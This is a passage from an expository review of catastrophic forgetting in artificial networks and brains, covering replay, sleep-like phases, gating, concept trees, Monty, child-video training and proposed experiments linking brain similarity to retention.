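Work by Ameya Prabhu and colleagues in 2020 suggests that when a network stores examples from past tasks, most of the benefit can come from the examples themselves. They trained a network from scratch on the stored examples and the newest task's data, with no other protection against forgetting. It outperformed many methods designed specifically to prevent forgetting.

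The contents of the store matter as well as its size. The robot model in *RECALL* succeeded in 72.4 per cent of trials overall when it replayed all its old data, and in 68.6 per cent when it replayed data from one set of tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. When it replayed only data from the tasks it was practising, success fell to 63.2 per cent. On the tasks it wasn't practising, the narrower replay lowered success from 90.0 to 83.6 per cent. Some cognitive scientists have suggested that a learner need only replay old material that resembles the new, because unrelated memories shouldn't interfere. The robot result suggests that this could leave other skills vulnerable to forgetting.

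*Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports that a large store of old examples greatly reduces forgetting but weakens the learning of new tasks, since old examples make up more of what the network trains on. With a small store, the network learns new tasks better but forgets more. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that replaying a few examples protects the representation better than the readout, and that this gap closed only when the network replayed nearly all its old data.

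A brain presumably doesn't keep thousands of exact images. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* proposes that the brain replays newly generated, typical members of a category, which would take less storage and help it generalise. The artificial version, generative replay, trains a second network to produce examples like the old ones, which an earlier copy of the main network usually labels. Van de Ven and colleagues note that good generators are hard to train on complicated images, especially when the generator has to learn in sequence. Generating the activity of an internal layer is easier but requires some pretraining.

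Generative replay avoids storing images, but the generator and the old copy of the network also take up memory. A fair comparison would give an ordinary network the same amount of storage for examples.

A language model can generate the old material itself, without a second network. In a small experiment, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying text the model had generated eliminated forgetting. Replaying either real or self-generated text worked best when training kept the model's next-word probabilities close to their old values, though ordinary training on the text did nearly as well. Replaying images is harder because a network that only classifies images can't generate them.

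### How replay can increase forgetting

Replay can also do harm if the store is very small. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues proved this for networks that compute weighted sums, even when the data contain no noise and one set of weights would solve every task.

Suppose a unit has weights (0, 0, 0) and correctly outputs 0 for two old items, P = (1, 0, 0) and Q = (1, 1, 1). It now has to output 1 for a new item, R = (0, 1, 0). Training moves the weights to the nearest values that give the correct output for every item in the current batch.

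| | No replay | Replay of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weights afterwards | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) |
| Answer to R (should be 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Answer to Q (should be 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Answer to P (should be 0) | 0 | −0.5 |

P and R don't overlap, so learning R alone doesn't affect the answer to P. Replaying Q corrects the answer to Q but changes the first weight, which P depends on. If P belongs to ten old tasks and Q to only one, replay raises the total squared error from 1 to 2.5. The weights (0, 1, −1) would solve all three items, but nothing in the batch steers training towards them unless the network replays P too.

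This example relies on an unlucky choice of item, but Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also constructed pairs of tasks for which replaying randomly chosen items increases forgetting on average. Replay can't increase forgetting if the network would have forgotten nothing without it, and it can't increase average forgetting if the tasks are far enough apart by a geometric measure of their overlap. The risk is greatest for tasks that are close but not identical.

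The effect also appeared in small nonlinear networks. One network learned to tell the digit 0 from 6, and then 1 from 7. Replaying two old images made it forget more than replaying none, and replay reduced forgetting only with four or more. When the network instead learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay always helped. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues suggest that because 0 and 6 look so alike, the boundary between them depends heavily on which few images the network keeps.

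They compare the effect to retrieval-induced forgetting in people, in which recalling some members of a category makes the others harder to remember. The comparison is only suggestive, because the human effect may have a different cause.

Wan, Ren and colleagues (2025) showed theoretically in *Understanding the Forgetting of (Replay-based) Continual Learning via Feature Learning* that replay widens the range of task relationships in which forgetting does little harm. They recommend storing examples that differ moderately from a category's typical member. Their result is compatible with the previous one, because replay can help in most cases and still harm particular pairs of tasks when the store holds only two or three images.

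### Sleep-like phases

In a sleep-like phase, a network receives no labelled examples. Noise activates its units, and a local rule changes each connection based only on the activity of the two units it connects.

In *Biologically Inspired Sleep Algorithm for Artificial Neural Networks*, Krishnan, Tadros and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary network with backpropagation, then copied its weights into a network whose units fire spikes. During sleep, a connection grew stronger when a spike in the sending unit led to a spike in the receiving unit, and weaker when the receiving unit fired without a spike from the sending unit. Afterwards, they copied the weights back into the original network.

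Their smallest network had ten inputs, 30 hidden units and two outputs. It learned two categories from one example each, and the two examples shared half of their inputs. After training on the second category but before sleep, the network failed on the first in 78 per cent of 100 trials.

Krishnan and colleagues traced the failure to hidden units that responded to both examples. If units specific to the first example favour the correct answer by 0.6, but training on the second makes the shared units favour the other answer by 0.8, the network gets the first example wrong even though the specific units still hold the right information. Sleep tends to push unequal weights further apart, so many shared units stop responding to one of the examples. Once they stop responding to the first, the specific units determine the answer. In most trials, no shared units remained after sleep. Sleep could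 not recover the first example when almost all the information had been in shared units from the start.

A second test used four pictures of 100 pixels each, divided between two tasks. Each picture had 25 active pixels, 15 of which overlapped with the others. Accuracy on the first task dropped after training on the second, and a sleep phase then raised accuracy on both to 100 per cent. With more overlap, the network still forgot something after sleep, though usually less than without it.

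When a network learned the ten digits as five pairs, sleep also revived tasks that had seemed completely forgotten. When a network learned photographs of 200 bird species in two halves, sleep restored performance on the first half with little loss on the second. Krishnan and colleagues say that sleep did worse than some forms of generative replay but better than EWC on this kind of test.

It isn't clear how much of the recovery comes from sleep itself. During sleep, the noise made each input unit fire at a rate set by its average activity over all the tasks so far. These averages take very little storage, but they give the network a blurred record of the old images that an ordinary network doesn't have. The researchers also chose the sleep settings separately for each set of images. Sleep with noise that carries no trace of the old tasks would be a stricter test.

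In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) again used noisy input and local learning rules to recover performance on old tasks. *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* reports that sleep gave a spiking network a single set of weights that worked for both tasks.

A more detailed model avoids the problem of informative noise because it receives no external input during sleep. In *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, González, Sokolov and colleagues (2020) simulated a layer of cortex connected to the thalamus. The model alternated between waking and deep sleep. Each memory was a sequence in which groups of neurons fired in a fixed order. Learning a second sequence did not disturb the first if the two used different neurons, but if the second used the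 same neurons in the opposite order, further training on it gradually erased the first.

If sleep came before the first sequence had disappeared, the network spontaneously replayed both sequences. Each ended up with its own set of connections, and recall of both improved. This is better evidence that sleep can rescue an old memory without a separate record of it, although the memories were firing sequences, not images. The rescue also depends on timing, so an animal that learned something conflicting all day might have too little of the old memory left by night.

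### Gating by task

Flesch and colleagues built a network to reproduce the garden results, and it learned gates that switched on different units for different tasks. Researchers can also assign gates at random in advance.

Random gates can work because any two tasks share few weights. Suppose each task uses a random fifth of the units in every hidden layer. Training changes a weight between two hidden layers only if the units at both ends are active, so a later task has a 1 in 25 chance of using any given weight. After nine more tasks, about 69 per cent of the first task's weights (0.96⁹) would still be untouched. But each task can use only 4 per cent of the weights between hidden layers, and little of what it learns can help the next one.

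The most common form of gating in continual learning is a separate readout for each task. All these methods need to know the current task, and the digit experiment by van de Ven and colleagues showed that this information is useful by itself. A study of gating should therefore also give the task label to the ordinary network used for comparison.

A network could instead infer the task from its input. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that this is itself a class-incremental problem, because the network has to distinguish tasks it never saw together. It can be easy if the tasks look different. The Atari agents scored only modestly higher when they were told which game they were playing than when they had to infer it. Two sets of similar photographs would be harder to tell apart.

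### Novelty signals and plastic inhibition

A network can also limit interference by learning only when something is new. In *A neuro-inspired computational model of life-long learning and catastrophic interference*, Afferni, Cascino-Milani and colleagues (2022) modelled part of the hippocampus with two safeguards and then removed each of them.

The model has 1,600 excitatory neurons that compete to represent each image. The first safeguard imitates dopamine, a chemical that the brain releases in response to novelty. An unfamiliar image activates the neurons only weakly, so dopamine stays on and the connections change. As a group of neurons learns the image, its activity rises until it switches the dopamine off, and learning stops. The second safeguard strengthens the inhibition of neurons while they learn. This makes them less likely to dominate when the next image arrives, so other neurons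 can learn it.

The model learned ten sets of four images, one set after another, and saw each image once. One version of the experiment used digits, with a different digit in each set. The other used views of the landscape around Lake Como.

| | Digits recognised: latest set | Digits: earliest sets | Landscapes recognised: latest sets | Landscapes: earliest sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards | close to 100% | 80–90% | about 70% | about 50% |
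| Neither safeguard | about 90% | about 10% | about 70% | 10–30% |

With digits, removing the plastic inhibition did more damage than removing the novelty signal, but with landscapes it did less. Afferni and colleagues suggest that inhibition is most important when images are alike, because the same few neurons would otherwise win every time.

In a longer test, the model alternated between two series of 20 landscape images, training on each until it recognised every image. The first series took 40 learning episodes and the second 46. When the model returned to the first series, it had to relearn only three images, which took five episodes, and after that it needed no more training on either series. With both safeguards removed, it never stopped relearning the images with different neurons.

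Removing one component at a time is the right design, but removing the novelty signal also changed how long the model trained. Without the signal, learning never stopped by itself, so the model studied each new image until a time limit. This longer training made it better on the latest landscapes. Some of the benefit of dopamine may therefore just come from stopping early. Testing a version that studied each image for a short fixed time would separate the two effects.

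The task was also easier than it looks. The first test mostly measured memory for particular images, and the model recognised only about 35 per cent of other examples of the digits, where guessing would give 10. The 40 training digits already occupied nearly all of its 1,600 neurons. Keeping memories in separate groups of neurons works while there are neurons to spare, and these experiments don't show what would happen when none are left.

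### Concepts that update by counting

Cobweb/4V sorts images into a tree of concepts, an approach loosely based on psychological theories of how people form categories. It is not a neural network in the usual sense. Each concept stores the average and spread of every pixel, along with how often each label occurred. Cobweb/4V sorts each new image down the tree and updates only the concepts on its path. It can also add, merge or split concepts as the tree grows.

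In *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation*, Barari, Kim and MacLellan (2025) tested which of these features prevents forgetting. They divided each of four image collections into ten parts and included one chosen category only in the first two. They then measured how well the system recognised that category as training continued on the other eight.

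| Feature | Comparison | Result for the chosen category |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganising the tree | Cobweb/4V with and without a fixed tree | less accurate when fixed, but still only gradual forgetting |
| Updating only one path | a neural version that updated one path or many | no substantial difference |
| Learning by counting | Cobweb/4V with a fixed tree, against the neural version trained by gradient descent | stable with counting, sharp forgetting with gradient descent |

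Updating only a small part of the structure, the feature that sounds most like the brain, made no measurable difference. Barari and colleagues call this result inconclusive because other properties of the neural version may have outweighed its effect.

The counting rule appears to matter most. After *N* examples, a new example *x* changes a concept's average μ by

Δμ = (*x* − μ)/(*N* + 1).

This is the slow-averaging rule from the theory of the hippocampus and cortex, except that the learning rate shrinks as examples accumulate. After 500 old examples and 500 new ones, the old examples still determine half of the average. With a fixed learning rate of 0.01, their share would be less than 1 per cent. The order of the examples doesn't affect the final average, so sequential and interleaved training give the same result for this part of the system.

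The counting system's stability did not come from learning less, since it also did better than the neural version on the other categories. But besides their learning rates, the two systems also differ in how they represent spread and combine concepts to reach an answer. A neural version with a shrinking learning rate would be a cleaner test of the learning rate's effect.

Extra memory may also contribute to the stability, but it doesn't explain all of it. The full tree can keep single training images as its lowest concepts. The version with a fixed tree can't do this to the same extent, and it was still stable.

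An earlier comparison, in which Cobweb/4V outperformed ordinary networks with replay, is less convincing. After each part of the training data, the networks kept 1,000 examples drawn at random from the old store and the new images together. With handwritten digits, each of the last eight parts contained about 6,000 images, so each draw would keep only about one in seven of the stored examples. After four draws, almost no images of the chosen digit would be left to replay. A store with an equal share for each digit would have been a stronger baseline.

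Predictive coding also replaces the usual learning rule. Layers predict one another's activity, and connections change to reduce the local errors in those predictions. *Brain-inspired Predictive Coding Improves the Performance of Machine Challenging Tasks* reports that networks trained this way did better on average than networks trained with backpropagation when they learned digits or clothing in sequence. They also did better than EWC on digits. The whole learning procedure changed at once, so it is hard to say which part helped.

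### A frozen network with a simple classifier

An adult monkey starts with good visual features, and a simple method gives a network the same advantage. A researcher takes a pretrained network, freezes all its weights, and stores the average representation of each category:

*m*ₖ = average of *h*(*x*) over the examples of category *k*.

The network assigns a new image to the category with the nearest average. Learning horses adds an average without changing those for cats and dogs. Accuracy on cats can still fall, because some cat images may be closer to the average horse than to the average cat, but the result is the same as if the network had learned all the animals together. The method doesn't need old images or task labels.

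Cobweb/4V resembles this method, even though it organizes concepts in a tree. It describes every image by fixed pixel values and learns by averaging, so its representation can't change and stop matching its readout.

The simple classifier also resembles the reweighting account of learning in monkeys, in which the visual areas stay much the same and later areas change how they use their signals. Because the features can't improve, the classifier will fail if the pretrained network doesn't already separate the new categories, as might happen with medical scans or an unfamiliar kind of laboratory shape. A method that changes the representation without causing forgetting should do better in those cases.

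Most experiments on brain-inspired mechanisms used small networks that started from random weights and learned digits. These networks had no good features to freeze, so comparing the mechanisms with frozen features would not be informative. The bird experiment by Krishnan and colleagues is an exception, because its inputs were features from a pretrained ResNet. Storing the average features of each species would be a natural baseline for sleep in that test. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that networks with pretrained features forget almost nothing even with very little replay, which leaves less forgetting for any added mechanism to prevent.

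Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, writes that many attempts to apply neuroscience principles to artificial networks have failed, often because we understand so little about the brain's computations. That may be true, but a mechanism can also fail because the network lacks the conditions in which it is useful. Researchers could test these mechanisms in a learner more like an adult monkey by adding sleep, gates or protected weights to a pretrained network and comparing it with the frozen version on categories that the old features separate poorly.

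## Does a network that resembles the brain more closely forget less?

Sleep phases, gates and protected weights are single mechanisms that researchers add to an ordinary network. A network can also resemble the brain in broader ways. Its units may respond to images much as neurons do, its architecture may copy the layout of cortex, or it may learn from visual experience like a growing animal's. A network can have one of these similarities without the others, so each needs separate evidence about whether it reduces forgetting.

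### Two scores for brain similarity

Brain similarity is how well a network's responses to images match those measured in a brain. One way to score it is by prediction. Researchers show the same images to a network and an animal, then model each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network:

predicted response = *v* · *h*(*x*) + *c*.

They fit the weights *v* and the constant *c* on some of the images, then measure how well the predictions correlate with the neuron's responses to the remaining images.

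The other common method, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitting. For every pair of images, it measures how much the network's activity patterns for the two images differ, and does the same for the brain's. This gives two matrices of dissimilarities, one for the network and one for the brain. The score is the rank correlation between them, which is high if the pairs that differ most in the brain also differ most in the network.

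Suppose a layer with two units responds to a cat with activity (3, 0), to a dog with (2, 1) and to a car with (0, 3). A neuron fires six spikes for the cat and five for the dog. With *c* at zero, the weights (2, 1) fit both responses and predict three spikes for the car. If the neuron fires about three spikes, the network has predicted its response to the car well. For the matrix score, the table compares distances in the brain with distances in this network (A) and in another network (B) that responds mostly to the background.

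| Pair of images | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 2 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Dog and car | 7 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Cat and car | 9 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Rank correlation with the brain | – | 1 | −1 |

The same network can score high on one measure and low on the other, because regression can put a large weight on a unit that hardly affects the distances, while the matrix score is computed without reweighting the units.

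### The missing experiment

A direct test would take networks that differ in how closely they resemble the brain, train each on one task after another and compare how much they forget. Searches of preprints found no such test using networks trained to match brain recordings, networks whose units form a map like the surface of cortex, or networks with a built-in model of V1. The searches did not cover recurrent networks or articles published only in journals, so a test may exist.

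Some experiments come close to testing whether more brain-like networks forget less. Sörensen and colleagues matched networks to monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex but didn't retest them on their original categories. Si and Qin's recurrent networks forgot under ordinary sequential training, so feedback connections alone don't prevent forgetting. But those networks weren't models of visual cortex.

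*Continual Learning with Self-Organizing Maps* (Bashivan, Schrimpf and Ajemian, 2019) combines an ordinary network with a self-organising map, a sheet of units in which neighbours come to respond to similar inputs. Many parts of visual cortex have a similar layout. The map sorts inputs into contexts without task labels and sends each context through different parts of the network. This is a form of gating, so any benefit may come from the routing rather than the map's resemblance to cortex.

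*Topological Continual Learning with Wasserstein Distance and Barycenter* (Songdechakraiwut, Yin and Van Veen, 2022) describes a method that penalises loops in a network's connections, which pushes the network towards separate modules. The idea came from evidence that the brain's modular structure helps it learn continually. The method also replays a small store of old examples, so we can't tell from its overall success how much the modules contribute.

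### A V1 result that did not last

In May 2026, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) seemed to offer indirect evidence. Leutenegger trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and repeatedly compared them with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 photographs. With backpropagation, the matrix score for V1 fell by 90 per cent after one epoch (a single pass through the training images). Predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), two rules that are more biologically plausible, kept about 70 per cent. STDP changes a connection according to when the units at either end fire.

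In August, Leutenegger traced the apparent advantage of these two rules to a software bug. The networks using these rules kept rescaling each batch of test images by that batch's own statistics, which hid the drift the study was meant to measure. The corrected figures below are changes in a rank correlation that starts at only about 0.05.

| Learning rule | V1 similarity kept after one epoch, as first reported | Corrected change after 40 epochs |
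|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 10% | −0.031 |
| Predictive coding | 75% | −0.040 |
| STDP | 69% | −0.018 |

Predictive coding now did worse than backpropagation, and STDP did better. Even this result is weak evidence about predictive coding in general, because the first layer's weights had changed by only about 2 per cent and the third layer had not learned at all.

The general loss of V1 similarity is also doubtful. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, Leutenegger (2026) found that untrained networks matched V1 better than trained ones when the test images were 224 pixels wide, but found no difference at 32 pixels, the size used in training. Each image's average brightness alone matched V1 as well as the untrained network did.

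Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, then compared the two kinds of score. With regression, the trained network predicted the scans better in two separate collections, and did so for all eight people in one of them. The matrix score depended on how he calculated it. In the original collection, the untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 of 28 versions of the analysis and clearly behind in 9, and the other 14 were inconclusive.

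Much of the untrained network's advantage came from a response profile that all the images shared. If the analysis doesn't subtract this profile, the matrices mostly reflect how strongly each image drives V1 overall, which depends on the image's contrast. A simple description of each image's brightness and contrast also predicted V1 better than any of the networks did. A small difference in V1 similarity is therefore a poor basis for claims about learning.

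Even the original result would not have shown forgetting, because the untrained network had no recognition skill to lose and then learned only one task. A fall in V1 similarity would mean that training had made the network's early responses less like V1's. To find out whether that change harms older abilities, researchers would have to train the network on one task, then on a second, and then retest it on the first.

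### Similar responses, different learning

How closely a network resembles the brain before it learns new tasks can't by itself determine how much it forgets. Suppose a researcher makes two copies of a pretrained network. They respond identically to every image, so they have the same brain-similarity score. If the researcher then trains both on the same new tasks but uses replay for only one, the copy trained without replay forgets much more.

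The scores can also miss forgetting after it has happened. Let network A call an image an animal if its first unit is more active than its second, which is right for the cat, the dog and the car. If later training rotates the activity by 90 degrees, the patterns become (0, 3), (−1, 2) and (−3, 0). The second unit is now more active every time, so the network no longer recognises the cat or the dog as an animal. But the distances between the patterns haven't changed, and new regression weights of (−1, 2) predict six, five and three spikes, just as before. Both scores stay perfect. (Many studies use a distance based on correlation, which a rotation can change.)

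Anthes and colleagues measured this readout misalignment. A brain-similarity score is computed without using the network's own readout, so it can't reliably detect this kind of loss.

If the training method stays the same, a network that resembles IT cortex may still suffer less interference, because IT separates objects well and pretrained networks whose categories overlap less also forget less. The benefit would then come from the reduced overlap, which a network could achieve without resembling a brain in other respects.

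Zhuang, Xiang and colleagues, in *How Well Do Unsupervised Learning Algorithms Model Human Real-time and Life-long Learning?* (2022), distinguish matching adult responses from matching how people learn. They used an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which people saw pairs of images in quick succession. People got better at telling an object from another when both images in a pair showed that object at different sizes, and worse when the object changed between the images.

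Zhuang and colleagues gave pretrained networks the same stream of images and let them keep learning without labels. Networks of this general kind predict responses in the ventral stream well once trained, but none of those tested fully reproduced the changes in people. Several newer learning methods did much worse than older ones that contrast each image with others. Mixing more old images into training helped long-term learning but could make a network slower to respond to recent ones.

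### Monty and separate storage

Monty, built by a research group called the Thousand Brains Project, copies a proposed architecture of the cortex rather than its recorded responses. The group builds on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's idea that the neocortex repeats one basic circuit, the cortical column. It proposes that each column learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with how the eye or finger moves.

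Monty senses an object through a small patch that it moves across the surface. It stores what it senses at each point using a reference frame, a set of three-dimensional coordinates that belongs to that object. To recognise an object, it keeps many hypotheses about which object it is sensing and where on the object the patch is, and updates the evidence for each one as the patch moves.

In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) taught Monty 77 simulated household objects one at a time. After each object, they tested Monty on all the objects it had learned so far, from new angles. Its accuracy declined only slightly, as similar objects became easier to confuse. A vision transformer pretrained on 14 million photographs forgot catastrophically, even though the researchers stopped its training on each object at 90 per cent accuracy to limit forgetting.

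Learning one object at a time is especially hard for the transformer. During each lesson, every image has the same correct answer, so the network can reduce its error by favouring that answer whatever the image shows. Leadholm and colleagues defend the design by arguing that an animal learning about fruits rarely finds them all side by side. This is reasonable, but it means the test combines the effects of forgetting with those of having no contrast between objects during a lesson.

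Monty's separate storage for each object is a likelier explanation for its success than its resemblance to cortex. Learning about a mug adds points to the mug's reference frame and doesn't change the bowl's. Leadholm and colleagues answer that Monty ends up with about 4 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 86 million, and that an earlier model with reference frames resisted forgetting even with a fixed capacity. They credit local learning, which changes only the part of memory in use.

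Monty has 4 million parameters and the transformer has 86 million, so Monty's advantage doesn't come from being larger. It could still come from separate storage, because Monty's parameters are divided among the objects, while all the objects share the transformer's weights. Local learning and separate storage are also hard to tell apart in Monty, because the part of memory in use belongs to a single object.

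A frozen pretrained transformer that stores one average per object would be a good control. Like Monty, it keeps objects separate, but it has no columns, movement or reference frames. If it remembered the 77 objects as well as Monty does, these features would not be necessary for avoiding forgetting, although they might still explain why Monty learns from so few views. Cobweb/4V, the concept tree that Barari and colleagues tested, already resists forgetting without replay or resembling cortex.

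Because Monty stores each object separately, the computation it needs to recognise an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows. Leadholm and colleagues expect later versions to merge models and reuse their parts, which would make objects share storage. Repeating the 77-object test on such a version would show how much Monty's resistance to forgetting depends on storing objects separately.

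### A child's view, in order

Most networks learn from photographs in random order, but a child sees one moment after another. Several groups have trained networks on head-camera video from a child known as S, who wore the camera at times between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The recordings total 221 hours.

In *Memory Storyboard*, Yang and Ren (2025) trained networks without labels on this video in its natural order, using the learning methods SimCLR and SimSiam. They then froze each network and fitted a new classifier to sort photographs into 100 categories. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the speech the child heard and tested whether a network could pick which of four pictures matched a word. Both groups also tried dividing the video into events of about three minutes and teaching the network to treat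 frames from the same event as related.

| Accuracy (%) | Photographs, SimCLR | Photographs, SimSiam | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Natural order, no replay | 5.8 | 6.4 | 27.5 |
| Natural order with replay | 38.0 | 26.7 | 36.4 |
| Natural order with replay and events | 38.8 | 41.5 | 43.4 |
| Shuffled video | 44.0 | 29.0 | 57.3 |

Realistic visual experience therefore doesn't remove the need for replay in these networks. Yang and Ren's networks needed surprisingly little, with a store of 50,000 frames (0.27 per cent of the video). Their network trained with SimSiam and events did better than the one trained on shuffled video. Jiang and colleagues stored up to 60 per cent of the stream, and accuracy fell when they stored less. Their shuffled network also made 400 passes through the data, so its lead over the ordered network partly reflects more training. Yang and Ren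 gave their shuffled and ordered networks the same number of training steps.

Forgetting only partly explains the poor results without replay. Neighbouring video frames look almost the same, so each batch has little variety, and SimCLR trains the network to tell nearly identical frames apart. Yang and Ren blame both this and forgetting. Because they fitted a new classifier to each frozen network, readout misalignment can't explain the low scores. Either the networks lost useful features or they never learned them. Testing saved copies of a network on scenes from early in the video would show which.

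*I Have a Stream* (2026) also found that a method that trains networks to fill in hidden parts of images did worse on continuous video than on shuffled images. It presents a version with different sampling and extra training constraints as a good basis for learning from video without long-term replay. If such changes work, low variety within batches may cause part of what looks like forgetting.

These results don't rule out the idea that everyday life protects a monkey's memory by showing it familiar things again. The networks without replay learned almost nothing useful, even though a child also returns to the same rooms and toys. But the recordings cover only 221 hours over 26 months, or about two hours a week. The networks therefore saw far fewer repetitions than the child did, and the experiments don't show how much a full record of the child's experience would help.

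Experience also becomes more complex as development proceeds. Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues, in *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), trained networks in three stages on video from infants aged 2 to 4, 6 to 8 and 10 to 12 months. Networks that started with video from the youngest infants, which changes slowly and shows simpler scenes, did best on later tests of recognising actions and objects. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* reports that early training modelled on infant vision also improved object recognition and depth perception.

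A good starting point could reduce later forgetting, as pretraining does, but these experiments measured only how well the networks learned, not how much they retained. Learning without labels may itself reduce forgetting. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Madaan and colleagues in which representations learned without labels were more resistant to forgetting than those learned with labels.

### Two decisive tests

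To test whether brain similarity reduces forgetting, researchers could start with copies of one pretrained network and train them further with the loss

*L* = *L*(recognition) + λ *L*(brain).

The brain term measures the network's error in predicting recordings from monkey IT, and a larger λ makes the network more brain-like. A comparison set of networks would be trained on the same recordings matched to the wrong images. These networks would get as much extra training but no useful information about the brain.

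The researchers would then choose networks of equal accuracy from both sets, because *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found that more accurate networks generally have higher brain similarity, at all model sizes. More accurate networks may also have had more pretraining, which reduces forgetting by itself. Copies of the same network would all have the same size, architecture and original pretraining.

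Next, every network would learn the same series of new tasks. The brain term must be off by then, because further training on old images with fixed targets would be a form of replay. The researchers would measure forgetting with the original and diagnostic readouts, and check that the networks had learned the new tasks equally well. If forgetting fell steadily as brain similarity rose, but only with correctly matched recordings, similarity would probably be helping the networks retain old tasks. The researchers should also measure how much the tasks' representations overlap, since reduced overlap might explain the benefit.

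The other test would follow the same neurons in a monkey's IT cortex while the monkey learned task A, then task B, and then returned to A. Both tasks would use objects that exist only in the laboratory, and the monkey would not see A's objects while it learned B. On its return to A, the monkey would first do a few unrewarded trials. The researchers would next record responses to all of A's pictures, and then measure how quickly the monkey relearned the task.

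A decoder from the first period of task A would play the part of a network's original readout. A new decoder, fitted to the recordings after task B, would be the diagnostic readout. The main possible results are:

| Monkey's choices on A | Old decoder | New decoder | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | The visual code for A stayed readable in the same way |
| Good | Poor | Good | The code moved, and the brain adjusted its readout or used more stable signals |
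| Poor | Good | Good | The loss happened after IT |
| Poor | Poor | Good | The readout became misaligned, as in networks |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | IT lost information about A |

To control for drift and the passage of time, the researchers would have to repeat the procedure with new objects and an equally long break in place of task B. They should also train a pretrained network on the same pictures in the same order. In 2023, Anthes and colleagues planned to apply their method to biological data, but the macaque in their later recordings learned no new task between sessions.

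The schedule looks feasible. At the pace of Griggs and colleagues' monkeys, learning two sets of fractals would take about ten days, and Bondar and colleagues followed some neurons for longer than that. But learning the values of easily distinguished shapes may leave IT almost unchanged. Objects that are hard to tell apart would be a better test, but Suzuki and Tanaka's monkeys needed months to learn such objects. An experiment that long would require electrodes as stable as those in the year-long face-patch recordings.
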